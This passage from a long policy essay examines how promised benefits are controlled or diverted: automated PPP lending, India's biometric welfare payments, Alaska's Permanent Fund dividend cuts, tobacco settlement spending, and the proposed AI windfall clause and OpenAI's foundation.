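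The fees also favoured larger firms. A lender received 5 percent of any loan up to $350,000, or $1,000 for a $20,000 loan and $17,500 for a $350,000 loan. If a clerk spent the same time on both, the larger loan was far more profitable. Black-owned firms tended to be smaller, so even an unprejudiced bank had a reason to process their applications later.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the effects of automating lending steps such as checking a firm's payroll. They predicted each owner's race from name and location, which a loan officer would usually see too. Black-owned firms received 3.3 percent of small banks' loans, 6.2 percent of the four largest banks' loans and 26.5 percent of loans by financial technology companies (fintechs), which had automated the most. Fintechs made 17 percent of all the loans but more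 than half of those to Black-owned firms.

That comparison alone does not show that automation made the difference, because Black owners may have preferred to apply to fintechs. Howell and colleagues therefore followed smaller banks that began sending applications to an outside software company during the program, and compared them with similar banks that did not. Before automating, these banks made 4.4 percent of their loans to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. The increase was still 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms, so only part of the gain came from serving smaller firms and new areas.

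A second test used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, a website that sent each one to a lender more or less at random. Fintechs approved Black-owned firms at the same rate as others. When an application went to a conventional bank, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12 percent, less likely to get a loan from that bank, and more likely to end up with no loan at all. Because banks bore no risk of default, prejudice plausibly explains at least part of this gap. Automation also made more difference in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which Howell and colleagues measured in several ways, including local internet searches and bias tests.

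The study is strong evidence that the people processing applications were part of the problem. One of its five authors works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders, as the paper discloses. The result may not carry over to ordinary loans, because the software mostly checked documents and did not have to predict who would repay. A program trained on old lending decisions could learn to treat Black borrowers as a bad risk, much as lenders did in 1947.

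### Fingerprints and payments in India

Automation can also reduce theft by the people who hand out a benefit. *Building State Capacity* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2016) examines a new payment system in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state paid villagers for work on public projects and gave pensions to poor older and disabled people. Officials could report more days of work than a villager had done, or pay the villager less than the record showed, and keep the difference.

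Under the new system, the government issued cards linked to the holder's fingerprints. Villagers collected their money from a bank's local agent, who checked their fingerprints first. Muralidharan and colleagues randomized the order in which 157 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, received the system. They compared official payment records with what households said they had received.

After two years, the new system handled only about half the payments in the sub-districts that had it. Even so, villagers there spent about a fifth less time collecting their wages, and the money arrived sooner. Households earned 24 percent more from the work program, while government spending on it did not measurably change. Leakage, the share of spending lost on the way to households, fell from around 31 percent to 18 percent. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that poor or vulnerable households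 lost access.

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the same three economists report a different result from the state of Jharkhand, where the benefit was cheap grain from licensed shops. The state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national identity number, before a shopkeeper could hand over a family's ration. Their randomized trial covered areas with 15 million recipients.

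The check did not reduce leakage, and it made collecting the grain slightly harder for the average family. Families who were entitled to grain but had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of the value of their benefits. This loss is easy to miss in official figures because the government may count uncollected grain as a saving.

The state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop's records showed unsold grain, officials reduced its next delivery. Leakage fell sharply, but families also received less grain. Many shopkeepers no longer had the grain their records showed, perhaps because they had already sold it illegally, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers. Muralidharan and colleagues did not randomize this second change, so other events could account for some of the drop.

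The type of fraud explains much of the difference between the two states. A fingerprint check stops people from collecting in someone else's name, but that was a small part of the problem in Jharkhand. The more common fraud was giving real customers less than their full ration. A family could pass the fingerprint check and still get 20 kilograms of grain instead of 25. In Andhra Pradesh, the reform also changed who handed over the money, so officials who inflated the work records had more trouble collecting the extra pay.

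The results also depended on how each state treated people without the new identification. In Andhra Pradesh, they could still collect their money the old way, which left some room for fraud but protected people the new system had missed. Jharkhand required a fingerprint check before people could receive food. Automatic enrolment, such as registering children from birth or tax records, also risks excluding people if the records are incomplete and nobody has the authority to add a missing name.

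### What local people know

Local officials and neighbours often know things that a national database does not contain. A tax record from last year will not show that a farmer has since fallen ill, or that a widow's sons have stopped sending money. If a program is supposed to help people in need, and need changes from month to month, somebody has to judge who is in need.

Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested how well neighbours identify poor households in 640 Indonesian villages (*Targeting the Poor*, 2012). In some villages, the government used a formula based on assets, such as a family's type of house, to choose who would receive a small cash payment. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A third group combined the two methods. The economists had surveyed the households' spending beforehand, so they could compare each list of recipients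 with a standard measure of poverty.

The formula was slightly more accurate, misclassifying about 30 percent of households, compared with about 33 percent for the village meetings. But residents were happier with the meetings' choices and complained less. The results differed partly because villagers judged poverty by a household's ability to earn as well as its current spending.

Alatas and colleagues tested for favouritism by inviting only village leaders to some of the meetings and the whole community to others. Leaders meeting alone did not favour their friends and relatives. But the payment was worth only about $3, so the leaders had little to gain from cheating.

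*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), by a similar team, studied a larger government cash program and records from several existing ones. Relatives of people who held formal village office were more likely than others to receive some of the benefits. But the economists calculated that ending all such favouritism would increase the good these programs did by less than 1 percent, because the elites were a small part of the population and often not much richer than their neighbours.

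This evidence counts against assuming that local control always leads to capture, but it does not apply easily to Mississippi in 1947, where white officials were deciding about Black residents who mostly could not vote and whose cheap labour benefited local employers. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, in which capture is greatest in the most unequal districts, is compatible with both cases. An average for Indonesian villages is also a poor guide to the worst places, where a national rule would do the most good.

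### Which control points moved

| Change | What moved | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Federal old-age insurance | Enrolment and payment went to a federal agency | Congress decided eligibility and left out most Black workers until the 1950s |
| Federal and state money for old-age assistance | Funding moved away from counties | State or local officials still judged eligibility and set payments |
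| Medicare certification | Use: hospitals could no longer openly refuse or separate Black patients | Private hospitals still chose which doctors could admit patients |
| Automation of bank loans | Software took over much of the enrolment work, including payroll checks | Lenders chose whether to take part, and fees still favoured larger loans |
| Andhra Pradesh payment cards | Payment moved from officials to bank agents | Officials still ran the work projects |
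| Jharkhand fingerprint checks | Enrolment: families had to link an identity number | Shopkeepers still measured out the grain |
| Indonesian village meetings | Neighbours decided eligibility | The central program set the amount |

The G.I. Bill would have needed more than one of these changes. Federal control alone would not have been enough, because the VA was a federal agency and its own counsellors steered Black veterans away from college. Automatic processing of home loans might have helped a Black veteran with a steady job get a mortgage, but a developer could still have refused to sell him a house.

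A rule like Medicare's would have come closest to fixing the problem at the colleges. The VA would have paid no tuition to any college that excluded Black students. Congress had instead forbidden federal officials to supervise the schools. Under such a rule, some southern colleges would probably have given up the money, as 214 hospitals did in 1966, and white veterans in those states would then have had a reason to press the colleges to change.

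## What happens to promised money once a legislature controls it?

A legislature that controls promised money can spend it on something else without repealing the promise. Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from its oil savings, and many bills to share AI wealth copy its model. But since 2016 the state has usually paid far less than the formula in its own law would give. American states also spent most of the money from a 1998 settlement with tobacco companies on things other than preventing smoking.

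### Where Alaska's dividend comes from

In 1967 explorers found large oil reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. The state's budget was $124 million in 1969, and in fiscal year 1981 it received $3.7 billion from oil. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of this income for future generations and stop politicians from wasting it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, a public wealth fund that receives at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar income. The fund held about $83 billion in September 2025, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

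The constitution protects the fund's principal but not its earnings. The state may only invest the principal, not spend it, unless voters approve another amendment. The earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the Legislature can spend through the ordinary budget.

The dividend formula is in an ordinary law. It has three steps, which the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* describes:

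1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years and take 21 percent of the total.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it by the number of eligible people.

The formula takes 21 percent of the fund's income over five years, which is slightly more than one average year's earnings, and assigns half of that to dividends. For the 2026 dividend, the governor asked for the full formula amount of $2,365.9 million, or about $3,700 for each of some 640,000 people. That amount implies five-year earnings of about $22.5 billion, 21 percent of which is about $4.73 billion.

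### Equal shares

Alaska's first dividend plan would have paid longtime residents more than newcomers. Under a 1980 law, each adult would have received $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there the whole time would have received $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

The state argued that the sliding scale would encourage people to stay, discourage residents from demanding risky investments for a quick return, and reward people for past contributions to Alaska. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the plan, seven of them under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The majority reasoned that a payment for years before 1980 could not persuade anyone to stay or invest carefully during those years. It also held that rewarding past contributions was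 not a legitimate purpose, because a state could then vary university fees, taxes or access to public jobs by length of residence. The opinion quoted an Alaskan legislator who had pointed out that the state could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

Alaska paid its first dividends later that year, at $1,000 each. The ruling kept the dividend universal, since a legislature dominated by long-time residents could otherwise have gone on favouring them. But the Court decided only how the state could divide the money among residents, so Alaska could also have complied by paying no dividends at all.

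### Who receives it

Alaska residents must apply for the dividend every year by 31 March, and the state denies late applications, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Filing Season* (2026). Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year. Anyone who was away for more than 90 days must report it and document an allowable reason, according to the division's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

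The state also excludes people sentenced for a felony during the qualifying year, people in prison for a felony, and some repeat offenders with lesser convictions. Since September 2026, people whose convictions were later vacated, reversed or dismissed have been able to ask for a review of the dividends they missed, but they have to request the form themselves.

Despite these conditions, most Alaskans receive the dividend. The division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* gives the following figures, from which the percentages follow:

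| Year | Dividend | People paid | Share of state population | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $992 | 630,937 | 87% | $626 million |
| 2021 | $1,114 | 636,895 | 87% | $710 million |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 625,912 | 85% | $2,055 million |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 624,354 | 85% | $819 million |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 624,489 | 84% | $1,063 million |

In 2024 about 90 percent of the population applied, and the state paid 94 percent of the applications. Take-up must be higher among eligible people than in the whole population, which includes newcomers, prisoners and others who do not qualify. Take-up of American unemployment insurance is far lower, at 30 to 60 percent.

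The number of people paid in Alaska hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, but the total paid more than tripled. The amount depends on the yearly budget, so simplifying the form would do little to improve the benefit people receive.

### The 2016 veto

For more than three decades, Alaska paid dividends according to the formula. In May 2016, during a budget crisis, the Legislature again approved the full amount, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker then used his line-item veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Lawmakers could have restored the money with a three-fourths vote, but they met in July without voting on it. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

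State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the dividend law moved the money automatically, so the governor had no budget item to veto. But the state constitution forbids lawmakers to dedicate revenue to a special purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund and required the fund's earnings to go to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs read those words as permission to commit the earnings to dividends.

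The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, reasoning that the exception covered money going into the fund but not money coming out. The judges found no sign in the ballot text, the newspapers or Hammond's own campaign column that voters in 1976 had understood the amendment as the plaintiffs did. They concluded that the dividend needs an appropriation, which is a legislature's decision to release public money for a purpose, and that a governor can veto it. Without a constitutional amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

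The risk had existed from the start, but few Alaskans had reason to notice it. The dividend depended on a yearly vote, but after arriving on schedule for 34 years it could look like a legal right. In 1980 the state's attorney general considered automatic dividends probably lawful, but a 1983 opinion cast doubt on this. The Legislature had passed an appropriation every year since 1982, apparently as a precaution. In 1994 the Alaska Supreme Court described the transfer as automatic, but it set that remark aside in 2017.

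### The percentage draw

In 2018 the Legislature passed a law that lets the state draw a set percentage of the fund's value each year for public services and dividends. The rate is now 5 percent of the fund's average balance over five years, leaving out the most recent year. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was about $79.9 billion and the draw was $3.997 billion, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026).

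The draw keeps the legislature from spending too much of the fund at once, but it doesn't protect the dividend, because lawmakers kept the old dividend formula without saying how to divide the draw between dividends and services. A full dividend in 2026 would have taken 59 percent of the draw. The fund's earnings used to go mainly to dividends and to topping up the principal. They are now the largest source of general revenue for state services, so dividends compete with schools, health care and the police for the same money.

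### What the formula promised and what Alaskans got

For 2025, the governor's budget put the full formula dividend at $3,892 per person, according to *Alaska Budget*, a summary by the National Association of State Budget Officers. The Legislature approved $1,000, about 26 percent of that. This was the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, KMXT reported in *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

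The 2026 figure is $1,200, which includes a one-off $200 for energy costs. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* shows how the main payment shrank on its way through the budget:

| Stage | Total for dividends | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's request (full formula) | $2,365.9 million | about $3,700 |
| House of Representatives | $992.4 million | $1,500 |
| Senate and final budget | $674.1 million | $1,000 |

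The extra $200 came from oil revenue, which had risen unexpectedly because of the Iran war, Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent. Even so, residents received roughly $1.6 billion less than the governor had requested. Keithley, a campaigner against the cuts, estimates the gap at about $1.8 billion in *The Friday column* (2026), based on a formula dividend nearer $3,900.

Lawmakers did this without repealing the formula, so anyone reading the dividend law would still expect a payment more than three times as large as the one paid in October 2026.

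### The tobacco settlement

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the largest companies, which agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. The payments rise with inflation and fall if cigarette sales drop. The other four states had already settled separately for about $40 billion.

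The state attorneys general who negotiated the tobacco settlement presented it as a way to protect public health and keep children from smoking, and the agreement names both aims. But it did not require states to spend the money on either one, so each legislature decided how to use its state's share.

GAO found that from 2000 to 2005 the 46 states put about 30 percent of the settlement money into health programs, about 23 percent into budget shortfalls and only 3.5 percent into tobacco control. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, found a similar pattern in 2024. States expected to collect about $26 billion that year from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and budgeted less than 3 percent of it for preventing smoking and helping smokers quit, about a fifth of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends.

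The 3.5 percent figure makes the states look somewhat worse than they were. They had sued over medical costs, so spending the money on health care was reasonable. The large share that went to budget shortfalls is harder to reconcile with the purpose the attorneys general announced.

Some states also sold their future payments for cash. A state set up a separate corporation, which borrowed from investors and promised to repay them from the tobacco companies' yearly payments. Suppose a state expects $100 million a year for 25 years, or $2.5 billion in all. If investors want a 6 percent return, they will pay about $1.28 billion for it today. The discount is reasonable, since money now is worth more than money later and the investors take on the risk that people will smoke less. But the legislature can spend the $1.28 billion in a year or two, leaving later legislatures with none of the tobacco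 money for the rest of the 25 years.

Some of the deals were much worse. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2014 that several state and local governments had raised about $3 billion through bonds on which they would eventually owe $64 billion. These bonds paid investors nothing for decades while the interest compounded. Selling the bonds also gave those governments a financial reason to want people to keep smoking, because falling cigarette sales reduced the payments that backed the bonds.

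### Is it capture or democratic choice?

Lawmakers who redirect promised money can argue that voters elect them to make such decisions. The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution in the 1950s called dedicating revenue in advance "a fiscal evil". They wanted each legislature to compare every use of public money on its merits, and one delegate said that supporters of a program "have to sell their viewpoint along with everybody else." On this view, a dividend that legislatures could not cut would be less democratic, because voters in 1980 would be deciding how much their grandchildren could spend on schools.

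The budget figures partly support this reply. Alaska's nonpartisan Legislative Finance Division projects in *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* that paying the full dividend and keeping services at their present level would leave a deficit of $1.8 billion in the first year. The state would use up its main budget reserve by 2028 and its spendable fund earnings by 2033. Spending on state agencies has fallen by nearly 17 percent since 2015 after inflation, so lawmakers have not used the dividend money to expand the government. They have mostly used it to replace lost oil revenue.

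Legislators also made the decision in public. The House approved its $1,500 dividend by 21 votes to 19 in April 2026, after four days of debate on amendments (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The same budget included nearly $158 million in one-time money for public schools. Alaskans who wanted a larger dividend can find out how each member voted.

The strongest objection to cutting dividends is that it takes a larger share of income from poorer families. A cut of $2,892 per person takes $11,568 from a family of four, which is 29 percent of a $40,000 income but less than 3 percent of a $400,000 income. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called such cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed." Some defenders answer that the federal government taxes dividends, so smaller payments keep more money in Alaska. Keithley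 replies that cutting dividends still costs 80 percent of Alaskan families more than other ways of raising the money would.

Alaska has no state income tax. Lawmakers cut dividends instead of introducing one or raising oil taxes. High earners and oil companies gained from that choice, but this does not prove that either group influenced it.

To help tell capture from democratic choice, researchers could look at who lobbied against the alternatives and whom they funded, then check whether legislators who took their money voted differently from colleagues from the same party and similar districts. Stigler's theory predicts that they would. In the tobacco case, the companies had an interest in weak prevention programs, so records of their lobbying on state budgets would be the place to start.

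Another test is whether the diversion stops when the budget shortage does. Alaska paid larger dividends in 2022, 2024 and 2026, when oil revenue was higher than expected, which suggests that the shortage was real. But those were also election years, and the Juneau Empire notes that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. If lawmakers kept the dividend low in a non-election year with plenty of oil money, the shortage would look more like an excuse.

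A third test is whether the people who lose can vote. Most Black veterans in Mississippi in 1947 could not, so officials' choices about their benefits were not meaningfully democratic. Adult Alaskans can vote on the dividend, but children, who lose the same amount, cannot. Future taxpayers have no vote either, which makes the sale of decades of tobacco payments harder to defend than an annual budget.

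By these tests, Alaska's cuts look more like democratic choice than capture. The weakest part of the lawmakers' case is that they have left the old formula in force and argue every spring about how far to depart from it. If they had openly replaced it with a smaller one, voters could have judged the new promise.

### What has slowed diversion

Constitutional protection has worked best. Alaska's lawmakers have cut the dividend by about three-quarters in some years, but they have not been able to spend the principal. Some states protected part of their tobacco money similarly. Oklahoma's voters created a trust in 2000 that now receives three-quarters of the state's yearly payments and can spend only the investment earnings. In 2006 Florida's voters required the state to spend every year on prevention a sum equal to 15 percent of its 2005 tobacco payment, with increases for inflation.

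These protections make it hard for lawmakers to move the money if a better use for it appears. Oklahoma's trust and Florida's rule cover only part of what those states receive, which may have made it easier for voters and politicians to accept them.

Public resistance delayed cuts to Alaska's dividend. In September 1999 the state asked voters whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and about 83 percent said no. The vote was only advisory, but no governor or legislature cut the formula dividend for the next 16 years. Equal payments probably helped, since every household that received one had a reason to oppose a cut. A smoking prevention program has no comparable group of voters, because nobody knows which teenagers it will keep from smoking.

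Resistance to cutting Alaska's dividend weakened when the state ran short of other money. Oil had paid for most of the state's services, so for decades residents could have both a full dividend and no income tax. Once oil revenue fell, keeping the full dividend meant new taxes or fewer services, and voters who opposed cutting the dividend disagreed about which they preferred.

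## Who would control the money under a windfall clause or a company foundation?

A small private board would probably control the money under either plan, and the public would have no vote on its members. The windfall clause is still a proposal, and it leaves the choice of board open. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a foundation that owns about a quarter of the company and picks its own grant recipients. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has a trust that can choose most of the company's directors but has no share of the profits to give away.

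### What a firm would promise

A firm that signs a windfall clause promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set it out in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded it into a long report with the same title and a legal analysis. They worried that AI might put many people out of work while a few companies' shareholders collected most of the gains. They wanted firms to sign before any had a serious prospect of such profits, because promising a payment costs little when the firm is unlikely to owe it.

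No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. Larks, a pseudonymous critic on the EA Forum, wrote in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that they knew of no firm that had backed such a promise with a legally binding trust.

The payment depends on the firm's yearly profit before tax, measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The rates rise in brackets, like those of an income tax. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the illustrative rates in both papers would work out as follows:

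| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share owed within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

For a profit P in the third bracket and world output W, the payment is:

Payment = 0.01 × (0.009 × W) + 0.20 × (P − 0.01 × W)

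A firm that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20 percent of the last $800 billion ($160 billion). The total would be $170.8 billion, or about 8.5 percent of its profit. An equal split among everyone alive would give each person about $21.

A firm that earned $1.2 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would owe less than 1 percent of its profit. OpenAI would owe nothing today even if it had no costs, since its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The clause would therefore share very little of the AI industry's wealth unless a company's profits became extreme.

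O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1 percent bracket so that firms would make small payments for some years before large ones came due. The distributors could then practise with modest sums, and a firm would find it harder to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

"The Windfall Clause" also argues that signing would cost a company little. Its example is a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward, with future payments discounted by 10 percent a year. It puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The usual discounting formula gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

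A firm closer to success would face a much higher expected cost. If it had a 10 percent chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, that cost would be about $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to become less willing to sign as their prospects improved, and called the project time-sensitive. AI companies have grown so much since 2020 that the time when signing would have cost them least has probably passed.

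### Who would receive the money, and who would choose

The 2019 paper covers distribution in a few lines, listing four aims (effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and the developers' own interests) and leaving the rest to future research. The 2020 report goes into more detail, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it is not a full blueprint. They leave open whether each country or each person should get an equal share, and whether poorer countries should get more or be paid sooner.

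The firm would sign its contract with one or more "distributors", which would receive the money and pass it on. The report sketches three:

| Distributor | Who would decide | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Expert managers from different countries | Projects that do the most good per dollar |
| Windfall Trust | Trustees | Everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, as equal beneficiaries |
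| AI for Good Fund | An oversight body, which could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives | Teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals |

Only the Windfall Trust would be formally universal, and even its trustees could invest the money for future beneficiaries instead of paying it out. The trustees might also offer to buy the firm or its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some of the donated money could go back to the firm's investors. It is also an obvious opening for capture, since the investors would gain if the trustees overpaid.

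The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund has the most detailed safeguards. Several managers would have to approve each grant, none could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country, and no country could receive more than a set amount. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle who would appoint the first managers. They suggest popular elections or a role for international organizations, and also giving firms some influence over spending to persuade them to sign.

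*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the windfall clause as a middle way between philanthropy and taxation. It says a distributor might fund charities, build infrastructure or give the money to governments. Money given to governments would have to compete with other spending every year, as Alaska's dividend does, and that competition has shrunk the dividend.

The clause settles only one of the six control points, funding, in any detail. Eligibility, enrolment, payment and use would depend on the distributor. Even if a firm signed an excellent formula, most decisions about what people receive could still be left to a later negotiation.

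### Could anyone enforce it?

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to promise away profits. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made carefully and in good faith. But they expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size, and they use the federal limit on tax-deductible giving, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide.

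A large windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a judge should consider what the clause was expected to cost when it was signed. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but nobody could have counted on that when the board granted them.

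This is a good argument for a company that signs early, but a weaker one for a company that already expects a windfall. Such a company would need a much larger benefit than goodwill among customers and staff to justify a promise with an expected cost of $200 billion.

Shareholders would find the clause hard to undo once their firm had signed it. They would have about three years from the signing to sue, and later payments would not extend that deadline. Even if a court found that the directors had breached their duty, O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to let the payments continue, because stopping them would hurt a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

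The distributor would be a party to the contract, so it could sue if the firm refused to pay. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even when the charity gives nothing in return. Some states, including California and New York, enforce such a promise only if someone has acted on it, for example by setting up the distributor.

The people who were supposed to benefit would usually have no right to sue. If a charity's managers misuse its money, normally only the state attorney general can take them to court, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The 2020 report borrows a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's charter would give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they strayed from its purpose. The Windfall Trust might work better still, because its beneficiaries could enforce the trustees'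 legal duties themselves.

A right to sue is worth little to a distributor that cannot afford a lawsuit. The AI researcher Jan Leike made this point in a 2020 critique that Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike*. Leike calculated that a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. His calculation assumes a much stricter clause than the illustrative one. Under the illustrative clause, the firm would owe about $2 trillion, but even that would justify a legal budget that no charity could match. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the distributor's lawyers and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

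A firm could also try to move its profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three routes:

- **Subsidiaries.** The firm could book its profits in a related company that never signed. The contract could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them.
- **Dividends.** The firm could pay its shareholders before it paid the distributor. That would be illegal if the clause were binding, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after its debts.
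- **Sale.** The firm could sell its AI business to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would make little sense, because the clause would also apply to the profit from the sale. Shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid at least what the business was worth to the firm before donations.

The argument about sales assumes that the seller wants a high price. Shareholders who owned both companies could gain from a low price, since future profits would then go to the company that had not signed the clause. A court might treat the sale as fraud, but someone would first have to show that the price was too low. This would be especially hard a few years before the windfall, when outsiders could only guess what the technology was worth.

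### Would the chief executive end up in charge?

Larks thinks the clause would mainly benefit the managers of a successful AI firm. In an ordinary company, profits go to a broad group of investors, including pension funds and anyone with an index fund, and a chief executive can personally spend a few percent of them at most. Under the clause's highest bracket, managers might decide where half of any further profit went. They could not spend it on personal luxuries, but they could spend it on political causes, which some billionaires value nearly as much. Larks also doubts that "all humanity" could sue over how they used it.

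If that is right, the clause could also make competition between AI firms more dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that a promise to share the profits would make losing the race less alarming. But a chief executive who expected a loss to put a political enemy in control of trillions of dollars in donations would have more reason to rush at the expense of caution.

Ben West replied in the comments that in all the 2020 report's sketches, the money goes to a body the firm does not control. Larks answered that the criticism concerned what firms would probably do in practice, where managers would have great discretion over the trust's makeup. Another commenter, Misha Yagudin, asked whether board supervision would help. Larks expected directors to stop gross abuses but otherwise leave the choice of causes to management, especially in start-ups where the founders hold extra votes or have filled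 the board with friends.

Delaware's case law supports Larks. O'Keefe and colleagues found one Delaware case on the size of a corporate gift. In that case, the courts approved a settlement that let Occidental Petroleum pay for an art museum named after its chief executive, Armand Hammer. The two sides' estimates of the gift ranged from 7 to 17 percent of the company's net income. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves conclude that courts have "no qualms" about managers directing corporate gifts to their pet charities.

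West is right about the sketches, but Larks has the stronger argument about an actual clause, because a firm could sign one without adopting any of the sketches. Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. One option on the list is an equal cash payment to every person, which Larks thought might be hard to carry out but which would leave managers with nothing to choose.

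Other critics would rather tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and may be harder to avoid. But they argue that the clause is easier to achieve in the short run, since it requires the consent of a few firms instead of a political majority, and that it can reach people outside the firm's home country.

A tax on windfall profits could also conflict with the clause. Larks points out that the clause applies to profit before tax, while American companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10 percent of their income. If a government taxed windfall profits at 60 percent and the clause took 50 percent of the same profits, a firm could owe more than it had earned. The 2020 report suggests letting an independent body decide when a fair tax should replace the clause.

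### Earlier promises to share a windfall

The 2020 report describes two earlier cases with very different outcomes. In one, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits, and the Congolese people had no say in the decision.

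Google did better. As it prepared to list its shares in 2004, it announced it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits "in some form", and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. The promise was small and came due almost immediately, so it is weak evidence that a company would hand over a fifth of its profits decades after signing.

### How OpenAI replaced its profit cap

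OpenAI came closer than any other leading AI company to adopting a windfall clause. It started as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and rights to more.

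The two arrangements favour the nonprofit in different futures. Suppose, for illustration, that all the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit owned nothing else:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
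| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the shares are better for the nonprofit until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion, and the cap is better above that. So the restructuring gave the foundation real wealth much sooner, but gave up most of the money in the extreme case the windfall clause is meant for.

The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

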